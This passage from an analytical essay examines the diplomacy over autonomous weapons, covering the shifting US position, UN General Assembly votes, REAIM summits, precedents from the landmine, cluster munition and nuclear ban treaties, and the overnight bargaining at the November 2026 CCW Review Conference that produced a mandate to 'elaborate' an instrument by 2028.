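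A treaty has the distinctive advantage of being harder for governments to drop, because although they can leave it, they have to do so openly. States can easily neglect a text that they can easily revise, such as the Declaration. Less than three years after launching it, the United States explained its policy on military AI to the UN without mentioning the Declaration.

Other governments share the American preference to varying degrees. The United Kingdom co-sponsored the Draft Articles. It did not back an Irish-led call by 50 states in October 2026 for a mandate to negotiate binding rules, though France, Germany and Italy did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Events in Focus (2026), which is critical of the opponents, lists Australia and South Korea with the United States, Russia, Israel and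 India among the states that have consistently blocked negotiations. In September 2026, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* reported that Russia, India and Türkiye supported the American preference for something closer to guidelines.

### The American change of position

In 2023 and 2024 the United States supported most of the proposed non-binding measures. It joined China and dozens of other countries in signing a "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. It also signed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not, as Hiebert notes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

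The United States voted for Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It gave up little by supporting the first, which recognised the expert group's work and left the group in place. It told the Secretary-General that his request for views was a "valuable opportunity" to make that work better known. In 2024 it also voted for a resolution, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, that asked for states' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

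In 2025 the United States voted against the new versions of both resolutions. The Dutch and Korean text provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and American forces. It added that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to assert control over the technology.

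Three days of informal talks could not themselves control anything, so the United States was objecting to where they might lead. The Dutch delegate had assured the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). But the American objection had some basis, because the Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated process on military AI in June 2025, and Bruun and colleagues consider that the exchanges could be a step towards one. Russia opposed the same resolution for almost the opposite reason. Its delegate complained that the text promoted a Western approach based on "responsible use", the idea at the centre of the American Declaration.

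The United States went further that day and opposed a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of those weapons. The committee approved it 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The US vote against Austria's resolution is harder to explain. The United States (2025) told the First Committee on 23 October that the expert group was the best forum for the subject and had made significant progress. Less than six weeks later, it voted in the Assembly against a resolution calling for the completion of the group's work. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration, increased geopolitical tensions and objections to the text all likely played a part. The most likely objection is to the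 phrase "with a view to future negotiations". Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records more votes against the paragraph containing it than against any other paragraph voted on separately.

The United States did not sign *Pathways to Action*, the declaration of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Distrust of the UN cannot explain this, because the REAIM process is outside the UN, and three months earlier the American delegation had said that it welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN". REAIM documents are also non-binding. China did not sign either, and only 35 of the 85 participating states did, compared with about 60 at each of the earlier summits.

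Horowitz and Kahn partly attribute the low number to strained alliances, since governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Hiebert points to the Pentagon's own priorities. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military use of AI. The American case against a treaty relies on careful national reviews, which such a strategy could pressure officials to shorten.

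Washington's closest partners on autonomous weapons have not always sided with it. Australia, Canada, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom all co-sponsored the Draft Articles, but they also co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. They can doubt the need for a treaty and still want governments to discuss the technology at the UN.

The American objection to a treaty has changed. In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate and pointed to basic disagreements among states. In September 2026 a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. By November the United States was arguing that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions.

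## Whether a treaty is worth having without the major military powers

Many governments that hesitate over a treaty agree with Austria that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, but they worry about who would sign. Kmentt wrote in his 2025 article that a common argument is that "all militarily significant states must participate to ensure effective ...", and that it appeals to Western states that share his frustration with the Geneva talks.

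The argument has three premises: rules on autonomous weapons matter only if the states that have the weapons accept the rules, those states will not accept them now, and a treaty without those states would restrain countries that obey the law but not their likely enemies. If all three are true, a state that fears a war with Russia does better to keep talking in Geneva, where Russia takes part, than to sign a treaty that Russia ignores.

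### Kmentt's answers

Kmentt disputes the claim that rules matter only if the armed states accept them. He argues that it is inconsistent for governments to wait for everyone to agree, because by waiting they accept, "for themselves or their adversaries", weapons that they consider unlawful. On this view, a rule is worth keeping even if only one side keeps it, just as an army should not torture prisoners even if its enemy does.

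This is a good reason for a state not to use such weapons, but a state can give them up by national policy, without a treaty. Kmentt needs a further reason for states to write the rule together, and one possibility is trade. He said in April 2026 that only a few countries are actively developing the technology, while every country will face the consequences. A treaty that barred its members from acquiring or passing on the prohibited weapons could shrink the market even if no major producer joined.

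Kmentt does not dispute that the major powers will refuse for now, but he objects to waiting for them. Few international issues enjoy universal agreement, he wrote, so insisting on it "effectively guarantees standstill". He called the stance "disingenuous" because it lets governments appear committed to multilateralism while they blame others for inaction. The charge is a little unfair. The governments he criticizes want the militarily significant states to join, perhaps half a dozen, and he replies as though they wanted every state. A Polish official can sincerely want Russia to be bound before Poland is. Within the CCW, however, the distinction makes little practical difference. Each of the militarily significant states can block a decision, so a government that waits for them there is in effect waiting for unanimity.

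Kmentt answers the concern about the burden on law-abiding states as he answers the United States, by doubting that weapons beyond human control offer much military advantage. He adds that delay is itself harmful, because the weapons will be harder to restrict once they have spread around the world. That argument holds only if a treaty without the main producers would slow the spread. It might not slow the spread of drones that armies or militias can assemble from commercial parts, and Kmentt himself pointed out in April that many of the components have civilian uses.

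### Three earlier bans

The nuclear ban treaty, which Kmentt helped to create, is the least encouraging precedent. States negotiated it in 2017 without the nuclear-armed powers. None has joined since, and there is no sign that any has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. Supporters expect it to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect in two ways. A major power would lose much less by joining a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the two-tier approach would let it keep most of them, whereas the nuclear ban would require the nuclear powers to give up the weapons on which they base their defence. But the members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up, while almost any army can afford autonomous drones, so a treaty on them would restrict its members from the start. It would therefore have more practical effect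 than the nuclear ban has had, but its members would also have more reason to fear being the only ones to hold back.

The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but members destroyed large stockpiles of these weapons. In a statement to a preparatory meeting in July 2026, Austria (2026) credited the cluster munition convention with having "saved countless lives". That claim is hard to check, though a destroyed bomblet cannot injure anyone. The treaties have less effect on states outside them. In an earlier statement, Austria (2025) expressed grave concern about the use of cluster munitions by states that never joined, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the present war.

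Members have also begun to leave. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the cluster munition convention. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty, citing the military threat from Russia. New members are still joining, and Austria welcomed the Marshall Islands and Tonga at the landmine treaty's 2025 meeting, but these two Pacific island states hardly make up for the loss of five states that border Russia.

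These withdrawals are the best evidence for the participation argument, because governments with a good record of keeping treaties decided it was too risky to follow a rule that their most dangerous neighbour ignored. They are also evidence that the treaty had restrained those governments, since a state that never wants to lay mines has no need to leave. The great majority of members have stayed.

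Both treaties prohibit a whole class of weapon, while the two-tier approach does not. Under the two-tier approach, Finland's army could keep the radar-hunting munition described earlier but would have to give up the drone released over a contested town. Finland's conduct suggests it sees the difference. In November 2025, while it was withdrawing from the landmine treaty, Finland was one of 44 states behind a working paper on the talks submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). The 44 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were not among them.

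### The expert text of September 2026

The 2026 talks tested whether the major powers would accept rules if the other states compromised enough. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew mostly during one week of meetings in March, when a group of African states backed it. Human Rights Watch put the number of supporting states at 76 after the September session. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership.

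The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Russia and the United States joined the consensus, but only after insisting on changes to provisions that most states supported. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law, and it no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons. It also omits the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

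The cuts removed much of what Kmentt had argued for, because his legal argument depends on people being able to understand a weapon and predict what it will do. Limiting the text to humanitarian law also makes it harder to use against autonomous weapons in policing.

The opponents also made concessions. The report defines the weapons and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. It also states that compliance requires human control and judgement. The United States had previously treated human control as useful guidance on how to obey the law, so accepting that sentence was a real but limited concession, and the report is not binding.

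### Rival plans for the Review Conference

States then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Under their plan, a group would negotiate for twenty-five days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol before the end of that year. The protocol would bind the states that joined it.

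Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference committee on the subject, suggested a slower version. His plan called for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding result.

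The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. Løvold had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did object, and from Tuesday states discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public.

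At a reception that Monday evening, the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann was already showing colleagues a possible compromise on his phone. States would prepare for negotiations and decide later whether the agreement would be legally or only politically binding. *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ, describes him trying the idea on a Peruvian delegate before approaching the Americans and Russians. The conference ended with a similar but weaker compromise.

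### The night of 20 to 21 November

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's two-year plan, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. The plan's wording then changed repeatedly. Magnus Løvold, whose organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of these changes. News agencies confirm the outcome, but Løvold's explanation of Russia's position is based partly on what delegates told one another.

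| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a draft protocol, by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument that would mix binding and optional provisions but be presumed to be a protocol, then the same mixture without that presumption |
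| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening the main provisions of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. Some states also wanted the future text mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This was close to the long-standing American position.

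Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. As the 6 p.m. deadline for the talks approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and small amendments. Some 100 states supported binding rules, but the draft Reuters saw would not have required states to take up such rules immediately.

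Treaty supporters made their largest concession during the night, when they gave up the word "protocol". A protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it, but an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, so even the 2:00 version was no longer a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Russia still refused. The head of its delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept "negotiations" of any kind, but other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Russia also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Both phrases had been removed by 3:30.

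The Associated Press reported that the final mandate calls for states to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, so the talks will run for another two years. The legal status of the result remains open, and adopting it as a binding protocol would require another consensus decision.

The word "elaborate" has a discouraging history in these talks. A draft mandate from 2021, printed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Campaigners complained that this did not allow the experts to negotiate a treaty. Five years later, the wording had changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", which is a little more definite, but states had still not agreed to negotiate.

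### Austria's reaction and Kmentt's forecast

Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). She said Austria had fought for a stronger position and would keep trying to regulate the weapons.

In April Kmentt had told the ASEAN meeting that the expert group was "close to the finishing line", and the experts agreed on a text less than five months later. He had also expressed a "clear hope" that the text would become the basis for negotiations and called the Review Conference "the critical moment", but states there would not accept even the word "negotiations". He had said that a strong and united call could help to overcome the hesitation of "a few remaining countries". The opponents were few and the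 call was fairly strong, but under the consensus rule one determined state was enough to block agreement.

### A path kept open or a veto preserved

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. States now have a common definition, a set of elements and a date, and the major powers are still taking part. Wollenmann told WOZ that this was one of the last processes in humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together, and that such cooperation was valuable in itself. Some supporters of a treaty preferred a weak agreement to none. Brazil had co-sponsored the one-year plan, but on the last evening its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands".

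Campaigners thought the majority had given away too much. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Løvold wrote that it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW.

Both descriptions fit the facts. The disagreement is about what will happen by 2028, when a binding protocol would need the consent of Russia, which would not accept the word "negotiate", and of the United States, which sees no need for new prohibitions. American policy could change again, as it did between 2024 and 2025, but Russia has consistently opposed new law since the first UN resolution in 2023. The campaigners' forecast therefore seems more likely, at least for a treaty inside the CCW.

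The conference strongly supports the participation argument's premise that the major powers will not accept binding rules now, but it weakens the case for waiting for them in Geneva. The majority gave up the protocol, the negotiations and the prohibitions, and got only the opponents' continued participation in return.

### Routes around the veto

The General Assembly could vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did for nuclear weapons in December 2016. States adopted the treaty banning them in July 2017. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, just over two thirds of the UN's membership. That would be enough in principle even if the Assembly required a two-thirds majority, but some of the 130 would probably hesitate to write a treaty without the United States.

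A government could instead invite willing states to a separate treaty conference. Canada did this for landmines in 1996 and Norway for cluster munitions in 2007, both after CCW members had failed to agree on a ban, and each process produced a treaty in less than two years. The host can set the aim in advance and need not give opponents a veto, but fewer states are likely to join.

Stop Killer Robots also points to Article 8 of the CCW. Any party, or group of parties, can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, now at least 65 parties, a conference open to every state must follow. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough, if they were willing to use this procedure. But states could still veto the protocol at the conference, because Article 8 requires it to be adopted in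 the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

When the CCW talks in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots predicted that countries such as New Zealand or Austria would begin negotiations outside the United Nations (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). In October 2026 both countries were still proposing negotiations inside the CCW.

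There are some signs that states could organise an alternative. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, four of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, also sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear ban talks, so they know how to run such a process. In 2025 Kmentt called for a partnership of states, international organisations and civil society with "the confidence to break out of the procedural deadlock". But after the conference, the open calls to move to another forum came mainly from campaigners, and Meinl-Reisinger promised to continue without specifying where.

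The new mandate may slow any such move, because hesitant governments can say until 2028 that the CCW is still working on the issue. Much would depend on France, Germany and Italy, which backed the Irish-led call for binding rules in October. All three make advanced weapons. They stayed out of the nuclear ban but joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, even though the United States joined neither.
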